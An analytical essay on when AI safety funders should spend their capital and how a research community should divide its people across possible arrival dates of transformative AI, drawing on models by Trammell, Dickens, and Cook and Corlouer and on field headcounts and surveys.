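Donors who invest their money and wait can give much more later. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 growing at 5% a year to $17 million after 200 years. Donors who care about AI safety probably have much less time. Money they still hold when transformative AI arrives may be useless, either because it is too late to prevent a disaster or because the world has become too rich to need donations.

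### Investing against a deadline

A donor who invests $1 million at 5% a year has $1.28 million after five years. On Ord's forecast, there is an 80% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then, so waiting is worth about as much as giving $1.02 million today. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance is about 45%, and waiting is worth only $0.57 million. The table also gives the yearly return at which waiting breaks even.

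| Years of waiting | Value of $1 million, Ord | Value of $1 million, Kokotajlo | Return needed, Ord | Return needed, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.04 million | $0.81 million | 3.6% | 13% |
| 5 | $1.02 million | $0.57 million | 4.6% | 17% |
| 10 | $0.96 million | $0.44 million | 5.4% | 14% |

An ordinary investment roughly keeps pace with the risk under Ord's forecast but falls far behind it under Kokotajlo's. This comparison assumes that a dollar does as much good later as it does now, which is reasonable for a small donor. A funder with billions can't assume this, because the best projects would run out long before the money did. Such a funder has to choose how much of its capital to spend each year.

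### A single patient funder

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) asked how much a philanthropist should spend now and how much to invest for later. By "patient" he means valuing a benefit in 2050 as much as the same benefit today, apart from the risk that something prevents it. The problem is simplest when nobody else funds the cause, because there are no other donors to react to.

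The standard method for solving the single-funder problem, set out in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928. Suppose the funder's capital earns a return of r a year, and a benefit loses a share δ of its value for each year of delay. Suppose also that the marginal value of spending x in a year is proportional to 1/x^k, so returns are logarithmic when k = 1.

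On the best schedule, the funder gains nothing by moving a dollar from one year to the next. A dollar saved for a year grows by r and loses δ, so the marginal value of spending should fall by r − δ a year. Spending must then grow by (r − δ)/k a year. Capital that earns r can support a stream of spending that grows at that rate forever if the funder starts by spending this share of it each year:

share = r − (r − δ)/k

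With a 5% investment return, a 1% discount rate and logarithmic returns to spending, the funder should spend 1% a year and let the rest grow. The formula gives a spending rate below the investment return whenever r is greater than δ.

Transformative AI can raise δ far above 1%. Safety work done this year helps if AI arrives in any later year, provided the work does not go out of date. Each year of delay therefore reduces the value of the work by the yearly chance of arrival, which takes the place of δ. If that chance is constant, it is about 6% a year when the median arrival date is twelve years away and 17% when it is four. The next table keeps the return at 5%.

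| Returns to each year's spending | Median 12 years away | Median 4 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Diminish slowly (k = 0.7) | 6% | 23% |
| Logarithmic (k = 1) | 6% | 17% |
| Diminish fast (k = 2) | 5% | 11% |

If returns are logarithmic, the rule for any forecast is to divide the capital by the expected number of years left and spend the result that year. Counting only the next 25 years, the expected number is 8.0 on Kokotajlo's distribution, so a funder who accepted it should start by spending about 12% of its capital a year. On Ord's distribution the expected number is roughly 14, and the starting rate is about 7%. The rule leaves out several things that matter for AI safety, including the possibility that the work does no good until it passes some threshold.

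### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens, who has written a good deal about the timing of donations, built a model with such a threshold in the early 2020s to test the intuition that donors should spend faster if they expect AI sooner. The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, and treats all donors to AI safety as a single donor.

In Dickens's model, donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Dickens gives both quantities log-normal distributions, which have long upper tails, so either could turn out to be many times its median. If the donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives, and the donors get value equal to the logarithm of their remaining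 capital. Otherwise everyone dies and the value is zero. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest expected value over the next two centuries.

| Median date of AGI | Best schedule |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | Nothing while AGI is very unlikely, about 3% a year from a few decades before the median, then less |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

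The intuition was right in this model, and the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with the shortest timeline Dickens tried. He considered it a toy model and gave more weight to the direction of the result than to the percentages.

The 5% ceiling comes largely from the value the donors place on money left over after AGI. A reader objected that a little extra capital is trivial next to the survival of humanity. An earlier version of the model gave leftover money no value, and its best schedules spent much more each decade, in some cases all the remaining capital at once. Dickens changed it because he thought the old version made the question too easy, since donors who can spend money only on safety research should obviously spend a lot on it.

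The new version also has a problem, because its trade-off between money and survival depends on the unit of money. Suppose the donors have $10 billion. If the model measures money in dollars, the natural logarithm of that sum is 23, and losing half the money lowers the value of survival by 3%. The donors would then spend that half to raise the chance of survival from 50% to 52%. If the model uses billions of dollars, the logarithm is 2.3 and the same loss lowers the value of survival by 30%, so the donors would spend half only if it raised the chance from 50% to 72%. Nobody can rely on the model's percentages without a separate estimate of what survival is worth.

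### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model and reaches a different answer. This model also has a single funder, but the funder buys two things. *Research* is the knowledge, people and safe AI systems that would make AGI go well if the funder fully controlled it. *Influence* is how much control the funder actually has over how companies and governments develop AGI.

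Let M be the funder's money, R its research and I its influence, and let x and y be the amounts it spends each year on research and influence. With the standard parameter values, the yearly changes are

change in M = rM − x − y

change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R

change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI methods change. Influence loses value much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies that listen to the funder may fall behind others. Influence also makes further influence easier to get. But the factor c, which measures how much influence a dollar buys, falls as more groups compete for AI developers' attention, from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022, and could eventually fall to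 0.02.

Research and influence combine into *preparedness*, S, according to a formula in which each can only partly replace the other:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives in a given year is then

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the chance is 50%, and l sets how steeply the chance rises around that level. The curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness raises the chance most when it is near 50%, about 6.5 times as much as when it is 4%. The funder maximizes the average of Q over possible arrival dates, weighted by probability and discounted by 2% a year for other catastrophes.

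Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should have spent each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

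The last two figures in the bottom row are uncertain, since the article gives slightly different values for them in different places. Difficulty has opposite effects in the left column and the others because the curve is S-shaped. When safety is hard, a funder must spend fast to get off the flat bottom of the curve at all if AGI is near, but does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part if AGI is probably decades away.

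Cook and Corlouer concluded from these results that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

The best schedule was usually 5–15% better than spending only the interest. Spending only the interest is a fast rate of spending in this model, because capital grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to about 10% after a decade. A funder following that policy would spend about 20% of its capital in the first year, compared with 5% if it earned ordinary returns of 5%.

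The gain is also fairly small in absolute terms. With the standard parameters, the best schedule scores 0.317, which is roughly the chance of success after discounting. If that is 15% better than the interest-only schedule, the interest-only schedule scores 0.276, about four percentage points lower. According to the same article, 10% more money raises the score by about 5%, and 50% more raises it by 22%. So switching from the interest-only schedule to the best one helps at most about as much as having a third more money.

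Cook supplied values for the model's roughly 40 parameters after thinking about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. In a later simulation that varied nearly all of them at once, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. For a funder who can change the rate once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. A funder unsure of the parameters therefore has much less reason to spend 35% than the table suggests.

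### Why the two models disagree

When the median AGI arrival date is about a decade away, Dickens's donors spend 5% a year and Cook and Corlouer's funder spends 25–35%. Much of this gap arises because unspent money keeps its value after AGI in Dickens's model but has none in Cook and Corlouer's.

The models also treat delay differently. In Dickens's model, donors can turn any sum into research at once, so they lose nothing by saving for twenty years and then spending it all. In Cook and Corlouer's model, each extra dollar spent in a given year buys less research than the one before. A funder who spends $100 million on research in each of ten years gets five times as much research as one who spends $1 billion in a single year, ignoring interest and decay. A funder who skips a year therefore loses an opportunity they can't recover, much as a researcher does by staying idle for a year.

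This second assumption seems more realistic, since a research group with ten times the budget does not produce ten times the output that year. But it can also support a slower start, because if organisations need to grow gradually, a funder who suddenly raises spending from 3% to 30% will waste much of the money. Cook and Corlouer recognised that returns might depend on how fast spending had grown, but left this out to keep the model solvable.

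In their model, competition for influence is another reason to spend early. If a dollar will buy much less influence in 2035 than today, the funder should buy some now, even though influence decays quickly. When research cannot make up for a lack of influence, this competition is enough to justify heavy early spending even if the median arrival date for transformative AI is as late as 2050.

The effect of investment returns is harder to predict. In the single-funder formula with k = 0.7, which matches the model's returns to research, a higher return favors saving more. If capital grew by 20% a year forever and the median were twelve years away, waiting another year would always be better. In Cook and Corlouer's results, faster growth leads to faster spending instead. This is probably because of the S-shaped curve, since a funder who expects to be rich can aim for its steep part straight away.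 Cook and Corlouer also found that a funder with ten times the money should spend a much larger share of it, which fits this explanation.

Readers questioned the whole approach. One, who had studied the timing of donations as a game between funders, said that treating all funders as one works only if a single person can direct all or nearly all of the budget, because otherwise each funder has to predict how the others will respond. The same reader found errors large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of emergency spending just before AGI depended on the unit used to measure money. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending, which answers that criticism but not the others.

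Another reader thought it would clearly be a terrible idea to lower the bar for grants far enough to reach the recommended spending rates. The model assumes an endless supply of projects of gradually declining quality. But funders may already have paid for every project that looks good, and the next ones could do harm, for example by giving the field a reputation for wasting money. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it hardly accounts for research that other people pay for. If others will do a great deal of research by 2045, the funder's money matters most before then, and a donor with long timelines should spend sooner than the model implies.

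### Spending most after the most likely date

Cook and Corlouer's article includes an alternative model in which the funder has a stock of skills, people, knowledge and trust. The stock grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The funder can use it up on *crunching*, meaning direct work that helps at once but soon goes out of date. About 61% of the work's value remains after one year and 37% after two. In every case Cook and Corlouer tried, the heaviest crunching began after the most likely arrival date of AGI. One reader found this counterintuitive enough to ask whether it refuted the model.

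Crunching should peak later for as long as the stock grows faster than the probability of arrival falls. Suppose the chance of arrival is 8% in 2030, the most likely year, and 7% in 2033. A stock that grows by 20% a year is 1.73 times as large by 2033, so work aimed at 2033 is worth about 1.5 times (1.73 × 7/8) as much as work aimed at 2030, if the returns to work do not diminish. In any smooth distribution, the probability hardly changes from year to year around the most likely year, so even slow growth is a reason to wait a little longer.

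Most of Kokotajlo's probability falls after his most likely year, so planning for a later date doesn't mean planning to be late. Dickens found a similar pattern when he applied his model to labour. In that model, if recruitment makes the workforce grow by 20% a year and the median arrival date is 2050, people should do nothing but recruit until 2050 and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

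So the late peak is mathematically correct, but it depends heavily on growth continuing. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the yearly chance of arrival is about 8.8% between 2029 and 2033 and 3.3% in the following four years, a fall of 22% a year. Growth of 40% would make up for that fall, but growth of 20% would not. The late peak also depends on work going out of date quickly. If work done in 2028 is still useful in 2035, doing it early covers more of the possible dates, and the peak should come sooner. Cook and Corlouer add that their timelines include almost no chance of arrival within the first few years, and that a higher chance would raise spending at the start.

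### AI labour and AI shares

Both models leave out paying AI systems to do the research, which could become an important use of money. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of an hour of useful AI research halves every year. A dollar that buys one hour today would, at 5% interest, buy 9.3 hours in three years. Even with Kokotajlo's 30% chance that this is too late, the expected amount is 6.5 hours. This is a strong reason to save some money, and it is partly because of the same prospect that Forethought advises funders to plan for a date closer to 2035.

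Cook and Corlouer considered that AI might speed up safety research, but in 2022 they expected this to make little difference to their results. The halving in the example may also overstate the case, because the price of computing power could rise if everyone wants AI labour at once. A funder with no experienced researchers would also struggle to tell whether the work it had bought was any good, so some of the money has to go now to people who can direct the AI later.

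The models also assume that investments return the same amount whether AGI comes early or late. A donor could instead buy shares whose value rises with AI progress. Suppose an ordinary fund turns $1 into $1.10 by January 2029 whatever happens, while AI shares turn it into $2.50 if transformative AI is about to arrive and $0.60 if not. At Kokotajlo's 28% probability, the expected amounts are nearly equal, at $1.10 and $1.13.

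The better choice depends on when money is most useful. If a dollar does three times as much good under early arrival as under late arrival, the AI shares are worth 2.5 units of good and the ordinary fund 1.7. If it does only a third as much, the ordinary fund is worth 0.9 and the AI shares 0.7. Effort may do more good under early arrival because the work is more neglected then, but Taylor and MacAskill expect the safety community to have more money than it can spend in that case. A donor who agrees with them should be wary of AI shares, especially if other donors to the same cause already own many of them. AI shares also help only if they rise early enough for the donor to sell them and for someone to use the money.

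### Current spending

The share that funders spend is their yearly grants divided by the capital they have reserved for AI safety, which is often a guess. Cook and Corlouer divided the $80 million that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) granted in 2021 by a sixth of its $17.8 billion, which gives just under 3%. For the FTX Future Fund, they divided $31 million by a tenth of $16.6 billion, which gives 1.9%.

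These figures went out of date almost immediately. More than half of the $32 billion attributed to the effective altruism community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after publication. The model's starting capital of $4 billion for AI safety is not a reliable current figure either.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 500 full-time-equivalent posts in policy, governance and advocacy. Suppose donors also pay for 500 technical researchers, and each post costs $200,000 a year with overheads. Present spending is then roughly $200 million a year. Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and expensive experiments would add to the total. By comparison, Taylor and MacAskill discuss funders who might have tens of billions of dollars to spend.

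| Capital reserved for AI safety | Share spent at $200 million a year | Spending at 5% a year | Spending at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 5% | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 billion | 2% | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $20 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $2.4 billion |

If the reserved capital is $20 billion or more, funders are spending well below the 5% that Dickens's model gives for a ten-year median, and further below the 12% that follows from logarithmic returns and Kokotajlo's timelines. If it is $4 billion, they already spend 5%. Much of the new wealth is shares in AI companies, and owners who can't yet sell them, or haven't decided what to give to, aren't ready to spend 5% of them.

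Even willing funders could not close the larger gap quickly. The same analysis found that policy and advocacy organisations grew by 30% a year. At that rate, spending would take about six years to rise from $200 million to $1 billion, and on Kokotajlo's forecast, transformative AI will more likely than not arrive before then. At 60% growth, the increase would take three and a half years. A funder with that much capital may therefore do the most good by paying for what the field needs to grow faster, such as experienced managers, people who can start organisations and staff to assess grants.

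## Dividing a community's effort over arrival dates

A funder who pays for the field to grow still has to decide which parts should grow. A community can prepare for several arrival dates at once, because some members can do work that produces results next year while others start projects that take ten years. Its *portfolio* is the overall distribution of its people and money across kinds of work and arrival dates.

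### The portfolio approach

80,000 Hours recommends that people in such a community choose their work in three steps. First, they list the best opportunities open to the community as a whole, meaning everything above a "community bar" that separates work worth doing from work that isn't. Next, they work out how the community would ideally spread its people over those opportunities. Then each person looks for ways to help move the actual spread towards the ideal one over the coming years. 80,000 Hours calls this the portfolio approach, a name it takes from Owen Cotton-Barratt.

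The steps work best if everyone will switch to any job above the bar. Real communities are only partly responsive, but 80,000 Hours thinks the steps are still a useful guide for them.

A community can divide its effort over arrival dates as well as causes. Quick work and slow work both have diminishing returns, so 80,000 Hours wants some members to aim for results soon and others to build skills and institutions that will be useful much later. A simple model shows how many people should do each.

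### The proportional rule

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the effort on a date adds the same amount of value. Let p be the probability of an arrival date, L its leverage, and x the effort the community devotes to it. For two dates, the expected value is

p₁L₁ ln(x₁) + p₂L₂ ln(x₂)

One more person on a date adds pL/x. If that figure is higher for one date than for the other, the community gains by moving someone across. It has nothing left to gain when pL/x is the same for both, so x must be proportional to pL. The same reasoning works for any number of dates:

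share of effort = pL for that date ÷ the sum of pL over all dates

With a 30% chance of early arrival, equal leverage and 100 people, the community should put 30 people on early-arrival work and 70 on late-arrival work. If it split them 50:50, one more person would add 0.7/50 = 0.014 on the late side and 0.3/50 = 0.006 on the early side, so people should move to the late side. At 30:70 both figures are 0.01.

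The next table applies the rule to arrival within five years, to which Kokotajlo gives about 55% and Ord about 20%.

| Leverage of early arrival compared with late | Early share on Ord's forecast | Early share on Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 55% |
| 1.5 times | 27% | 65% |
| 3 times | 43% | 79% |

The multiplier of 3 comes from Levin's survey-based guess, and Forethought gives reasons to doubt that early arrival has more leverage at all.

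Leverage (L) in this formula has to mean the value of effort when both dates receive the same amount. The logarithm already reduces the value of adding people to a crowded date, so a planner who also raises L because few people work on early arrival counts the same neglect twice. The division also has to account for future recruits, whom the community doesn't control yet. Suppose the two dates have equal weight, 100 people are available now, and later recruits will add the equivalent of 60 people to late-arrival work. The best division of the total of 160 is 80 on each date, so 80 of today's people should work on early arrival and 20 on late arrival.

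The community doesn't have to hit the ideal split exactly. If the best split is 30:70, a split of 20:80 does as much harm as losing 3% of the people, and 40:60 as much as losing 2%. A split of 10:90 is equivalent to losing 14%, and 1:99 to losing more than half. Under the formula, leaving a date with nobody is infinitely bad. That overstates the harm, since governments and companies would do some of the work anyway, but it still suggests that a community should worry mainly about dates it has almost ignored.

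### Where the spread comes from

Spreading effort according to the proportional rule raises the average return. In this respect it differs from a financial portfolio, where an investor buys many different shares to avoid a large loss and accepts a lower average return in exchange.

Suppose, as Cotton-Barratt does, that solving the safety problem would take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Suppose also that a community has 10,000 researcher-years to divide, that transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, and that work aimed at one arrival date is useless for the other.

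| Researcher-years on early arrival | On late arrival | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 57% |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 58% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 47% |

The only outcomes here are success and failure, and the community wants the highest chance of success, so its attitude to risk doesn't affect how it divides its effort over arrival dates.

If returns didn't diminish, everyone should work on whichever date had the higher product of probability and leverage, however small the difference. The more slowly returns diminish, the closer the best split comes to that extreme. On the curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, where marginal value is inversely proportional to total effort raised to the power 0.375, the best split for a 30:70 weighting is about 10:90. With a power of 2, it is about 40:60.

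The rule describes how the whole community should divide its effort, so individual members shouldn't each copy it. Suppose 200 people work on early arrival and 800 on late arrival, when the ideal split is 300 and 700. An extra person adds 0.3/200 = 0.0015 by working on early arrival and 0.7/800 ≈ 0.0009 by working on late arrival. A newcomer should therefore spend all her time on early arrival, where each hour adds more. She can leave the balance to others, though her own work may well target the wrong date.

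A funder large enough to close the gap has to split its money. Suppose it controls 200 of the 1,000 units of effort, and everyone else has put 200 into early arrival and 600 into late arrival. The funder should put 100 into each, because 100 units are enough to bring early-arrival work up to 300.

### Hedging and betting

*Hedging* means putting more effort into a scenario than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging to betting on early arrival, though he isn't sure.

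The proportional rule can distinguish hedging from betting. A community is hedging if the share of effort it gives early arrival is more than the probability of early arrival, but no more than that probability times its leverage. It is betting if the share is more than any plausible leverage would support. We can tell which it is doing by calculating how much leverage would justify its split.

| Share of effort on arrival within five years | Leverage needed on Ord's forecast | Leverage needed on Kokotajlo's forecast |
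|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 9 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 36 | 7.4 |

A community with 70% of its people on early-arrival work would be hedging modestly if Kokotajlo is right. On Ord's forecast, the same allocation looks like a bet on early arrival, because justifying it would require a multiplier three times as large as Levin's.

Ord returned to the subject in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin. He accepted that work that prepares for an early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but rejected the blanket advice to take on only projects that produce results within a year or two. He would prefer people to specialise while the community as a whole covers the range of possible dates. He thinks it is fine to choose a time horizon, as long as people don't treat it as certain and don't all choose the same one.

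Ord also warned that companies betting on an early arrival might give up their principles to please whoever currently holds power, and that safety researchers might do the same to please whichever companies currently lead. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s, those politicians and companies may no longer be important, and the people who courted them will have damaged their reputations for nothing. People who bet on an early arrival may also overlook whole projects. Ord thinks trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless with two years left, but could be the most important thing to do with ten years left.

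### Assigning people by skill

People differ in what they can do by each date, so the community also has to decide who should prepare for which date. Suppose it has three members.

| Person | Output in early-arrival work | Output in late-arrival work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Policy worker | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Let w be the weight of early arrival, meaning its probability times its leverage as a share of the total for both dates. The value of an assignment is

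w × ln(early output) + (1 − w) × ln(late output)

The next table leaves out the two assignments that put everyone on the same date.

| Who does early-arrival work | Early output | Late output | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 6 | 7 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| Researcher and policy worker | 9 | 4 | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Policy worker | 3 | 8 | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| Researcher and student | 7 | 3 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
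| Policy worker and student | 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Student | 1 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

At w = 0.5, the researcher should do early-arrival work, while the student and the policy worker should prepare for late arrival. The policy worker should switch to early-arrival work once w passes about 0.58. The researcher is as good as the student at late-arrival work and better than the policy worker, but the community gains more from having the researcher do early-arrival work.

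People generally move to early-arrival work in the order of their ratios, as in Ricardo's test for trading countries. The one exception in this example is when w is below 0.16. The policy worker should then be the only one doing early-arrival work, because early arrival warrants so little effort that a researcher's full time would be too much. The exception disappears if people can divide their time, and it hardly matters in a large community.

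Suppose the community has 100 people of each kind. The number who should do early-arrival work then depends on the forecast as follows.

| Forecast and leverage of early arrival | w | Researchers | Policy workers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, equal leverage | 0.20 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Ord, 3 times | 0.43 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo, equal leverage | 0.55 | 100 | 38 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo, 3 times | 0.79 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

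No student should switch to early-arrival work until w passes 0.9. So even a community that accepts Kokotajlo's forecast and Levin's multiplier should let all of these students prepare for later, unless they can find early-arrival work where they would produce much more than 1 unit. The policy workers are equally good at both kinds of work, and their best choice changes most with the forecast.

These outputs are invented, and real people can estimate their own only roughly. But a person's ratio is easier to estimate than the ideal assignment for everyone. Someone who thinks she would do far more good ten years from now than today can be fairly confident that others should move to early-arrival work before she does.

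### When everyone sees the same gap

Advising people to join the side that is short of effort can cause the same overreaction as a survey that reports a shortage of operations staff. In the community of 1,000, 200 people work on early arrival and 300 are needed. If half of the other 800 read about the gap and moved, 600 people would be working on early arrival. The original imbalance was as bad as losing 3% of the community, and the new one would be as bad as losing 17%.

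People can avoid this without a central planner. If each of the 800 moves with a probability of one in eight, about 100 will move, and the number will probably be within 20 of that. The result is better still if those with the highest ratios go first and everyone else waits for a fresh count. But retraining can take a year or more, and people who have decided to move may not show up in any count during that time. It would therefore help if organisations that announce a shortage also said how many people they need and how many have already applied.

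Nobody can see the community's whole portfolio of work. Ord gives this as the reason he can't tell whether the community is hedging across arrival dates or betting on one. Most projects aren't tied to a particular date, and a study of how current models reason might help if transformative AI arrives in 2028, if it arrives in 2038, or in either case. Much of the relevant work also goes on in universities, companies and government departments that don't describe it as AI safety.

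Finding out how the field's effort is split by arrival date would probably be worth some people's time. 80,000 Hours argues that information is worth more in a community than to one person, because everyone can act on it, and very roughly suggests that a community should devote 5–30% of its resources to getting it. For a field of about 1,100 people, that would be 55 to 330 people. The count of projects by arrival date that Delaney suggests would need only a few. Small errors in the split do little harm, so even a crude count could be enough to show whether there is a serious imbalance.

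### Carry-over between dates

The proportional rule assumes that work aimed at one date is useless if transformative AI arrives at another. In a reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, argued that this assumption is wrong and that correcting it strengthens the case for early-arrival work. He expects most work aimed at early arrival to remain useful, and to do little harm, if transformative AI arrives later. Work aimed at late arrival seems to him less useful if transformative AI arrives early.

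The model can include this. Let c be the share of early-arrival work that also counts as late-arrival work. When someone moves from the late side to the early side, late-arrival work now loses only 1 − c of a person. The best early share rises from w to

w / (1 − c)

up to a maximum of 100%. If a share d of late-arrival work also helps under early arrival, the best early share is

w / (1 − c) − (1 − w) × d / (1 − d)

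| Forecast and leverage of early arrival | No carry-over | Half of early work carries over | Half of early work and a fifth of late work carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, equal leverage | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Ord, 1.5 times | 27% | 55% | 36% |
| Ord, 3 times | 43% | 86% | 71% |
| Kokotajlo, equal leverage | 55% | 100% | 99% |

Carry-over makes as much difference as the choice of forecaster. With a leverage of 3 and half of early-arrival work carrying over, a community that accepts Ord's forecast should put 86% of its people on early arrival. Greenblatt concluded that most people should focus on early arrival, and the formula gives the same result if his assumptions are right. He put the chance of fully automating AI research and development within five years at about 50%, so even with equal leverage, half of early-arrival work carrying over would justify putting everyone on early arrival.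 He allowed that he might mean most of the labour weighted by quality, which would leave room for the students in the earlier example.

How much value carries over to later dates depends heavily on the type of work. At the rates of decay in Cook and Corlouer's model, research done for an arrival in 2028 would keep 81% of its value in 2035, while crunching would keep only 3%. If early-arrival work is mostly like their research, the community has hardly any reason to aim at later dates separately. If it is mostly checking particular models shortly before release, the original proportional rule is nearly right.

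Researchers' experience, like their results, can still be useful if transformative AI arrives later than they planned for. Someone who spends 2027 testing models will be a more experienced researcher in 2035, even if those models are obsolete by then. A doctoral student due to finish in 2031 will have less to offer if transformative AI arrives in 2029. This supports Greenblatt's claim about the direction of carry-over, at least for research careers.

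One reader of his reply doubted that early-arrival work does so little harm later. The reader pointed out that AI companies have justified pushing the frontier forward by arguing that powerful AI may come soon and that they should therefore be at the frontier to make it safe. Such work would leave people who prepare for late arrival worse off, so c would be negative. If each unit of early-arrival work cancelled half a unit of late-arrival work, the best early share on Ord's forecast with a leverage of 3 would fall from 43% to 29%. Ord's warning about compromised principles concerns the same kind of harm. Greenblatt's argument is therefore much stronger for testing, security and research on current systems than for building new systems or courting the people in power.

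### What the field looks like

The best count of the field is still the 2025 one that supplied the earlier figure of 500 policy and advocacy staff. It also lists 68 active technical organisations with the equivalent of 620 full-time staff, bringing the total to about 1,100, compared with about 400 in a similar estimate from 2022. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures shows staff numbers growing by 21% a year.

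The person who compiled the count found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The count is too low in some places and too high in others. A member of one Berkeley research centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. A member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned transformative AI. One technical group is listed twice. Chinese institutes and academics who don't call their work AI safety are mostly missing.

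The list sorts technical staff by subject, which gives some idea of the dates they are working towards.

| Subject | Full-time staff | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 13% |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI could do) | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Everything else | 419 | 68% |

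If the first three subjects are early-arrival work and agent foundations is late-arrival work, the early share could be anywhere from 31% to 99%, depending on what the other 419 people are doing. A community following Ord's forecast with a leverage of 3 and no carry-over should have 43% of its people on early-arrival work, so the count is compatible with either too little of it or far too much. The count does show that very few people work on agent foundations, the clearest example of slow theoretical research. Some of the remaining work, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), could produce useful results at almost any date.

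Evidence about skills is more informative about slow work. John Teichman of MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. His EA Forum report presents his impressions from the interviews, not statistics, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research.

Technical organisations said they lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Even well-funded organisations can't take on many juniors, because each supervisor can supervise only a few well. They therefore hire people who can work independently from the start. The skill they found hardest to develop was research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and judge how much to attempt. In governance, they wanted people who had worked in government, since much of what officials know about timing, procedure and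 relationships can't be learned from reading.

Most of the technical organisations preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research programme. But they expected AI to take over much of that work, and a majority expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. They also expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. Teichman's team had not formally checked the predictions in a similar 2024 report, but its impression was that they were right about the direction of change.

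The field trains many junior researchers. A spring 2026 review of hiring needs estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish safety research fellowships this year, at least three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so talented beginners are plentiful. The review also found shortages of research managers and senior operations staff, and estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide assess AI safety grants.

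A third source is a February 2026 survey of people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields. The organisers had permission to publish 59 people's answers. The median respondent gave a 25% chance by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2033, of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. On those odds, a community that devotes half its effort to arrival by 2030 would need a leverage of 3 to justify that share, and one that devotes 80% would need 12.

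Respondents also rated whether areas should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to seize power scored +0.78, and improving the long-run future scored +0.51. Work against misaligned AI scored −0.14, mainly because of respondents who expected AI to arrive after 2032. When asked to choose up to three fields that deserved significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked highest.

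The survey asked about risks and fields, so its results don't show a preference for slow work. An advocate, for example, can campaign for a law next month or build a movement over ten years. One critic pointed out that the organisers had chosen people with similar views and circulated memos that favoured some of the more popular answers. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

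The headcount can't confirm Ord's suspicion that the community undervalues slow work, and if Greenblatt is right about carry-over, concentrating heavily on early arrival may be sensible. The shortages are better evidence for Ord's suspicion, because supervisors, experienced officials and people with research taste all take years to develop, while three-month fellowships produce beginners faster than organisations can absorb them.

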